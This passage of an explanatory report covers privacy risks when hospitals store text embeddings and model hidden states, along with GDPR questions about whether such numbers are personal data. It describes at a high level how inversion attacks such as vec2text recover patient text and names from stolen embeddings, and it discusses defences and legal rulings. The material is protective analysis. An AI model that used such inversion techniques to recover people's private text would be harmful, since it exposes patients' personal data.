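| Deleting embeddings with their source text | Someone who breaks in later | Someone who already has a copy |
| Processing text locally | Cloud provider; observer of the connection to it | Malware or a dishonest employee at the hospital |

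The attack by Elaasar and Lopes requires both stolen embeddings and queries to the encoder, so the hospital can stop it by blocking either. They recommend access controls for stored embeddings. Query limits are harder to set. A wide vec2text search sends thousands of queries per embedding, but the version they used needs only a handful once its networks are trained. Training takes millions of embeddings, but an attacker collecting them may look like any customer with a large document collection.

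Deletion has to cover the embeddings as well as the text. Elaasar and Lopes warn that an organisation may discard text to reduce the data it holds, yet keep embeddings from which an attacker can recover the text. The hospital should also check that deleted entries are erased from both its database and its backups, since *Ghost Vectors* found embeddings still in storage after a database had marked them as deleted.

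If a hospital processes everything locally, it does not have to trust a provider, but it needs its own hardware and can use only models it can run itself. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a compromise in which a cloud service searches encrypted embeddings and the user's own machine generates the answer. This exposes less data to the cloud service, but the system is more complicated and the user needs more computing power.

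### Are these numbers personal data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if the holder of the information or someone else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. If embeddings or parameters are personal data, whoever holds them needs a legal basis to do so, and the people they relate to may have the right to see them or have them deleted.

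Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model's parameters are not personal data. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, it reasoned that training turns the text into abstract mathematical representations, and that it "remains doubtful whether any extractable data records constitute personal data".

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took the less general position that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so authorities have to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from its training set, through direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. Judging each case fits the extraction experiments better than a single rule for all models, because the same model can reproduce most of a famous book and reveal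 nothing about a patient whose name appeared once.

Two courts have since considered what parameters contain, both in copyright cases. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Neither court decided whether parameters are personal data, but the Munich court rejected the idea that text is no longer stored once training has turned it into numbers.

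For embeddings, a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in September 2025 may matter more. An EU agency had replaced the names on people's comments with codes and passed the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The court held that such data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives them, because some recipients may be unable to identify the people. By this reasoning, embeddings of patient notes are personal data for a hospital that can link them to its patients. Their status for the hospital's partner would depend on whether the partner could realistically recover names or other identifying details. A partner that could run vec2text, which recovered most full names from embeddings of short hospital notes, would struggle to argue that it couldn't identify patients.

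Nikolaou and colleagues make the strongest claim about hidden states, which they call "the prompt in disguise". They argue that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states should have the same legal duties as someone who handles the prompt itself, because their attack can recover the prompt exactly. They point out that the Hamburg authority considered training data in parameters, not the hidden states that a model computes from a user's new text.

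The argument for treating hidden states as personal data is convincing when someone has the model's parameters and the states at every position, since they can then recover the text in seconds or minutes. It is weaker for the last hidden state alone, because there is no known efficient method for recovering the exact text from it, and the legal test depends on what people are reasonably likely to be able to do. The text and its hidden states also count as personal data only if the prompt concerns an identifiable person. A question about the boiling point of water would not qualify unless the provider could link it to the person who asked.
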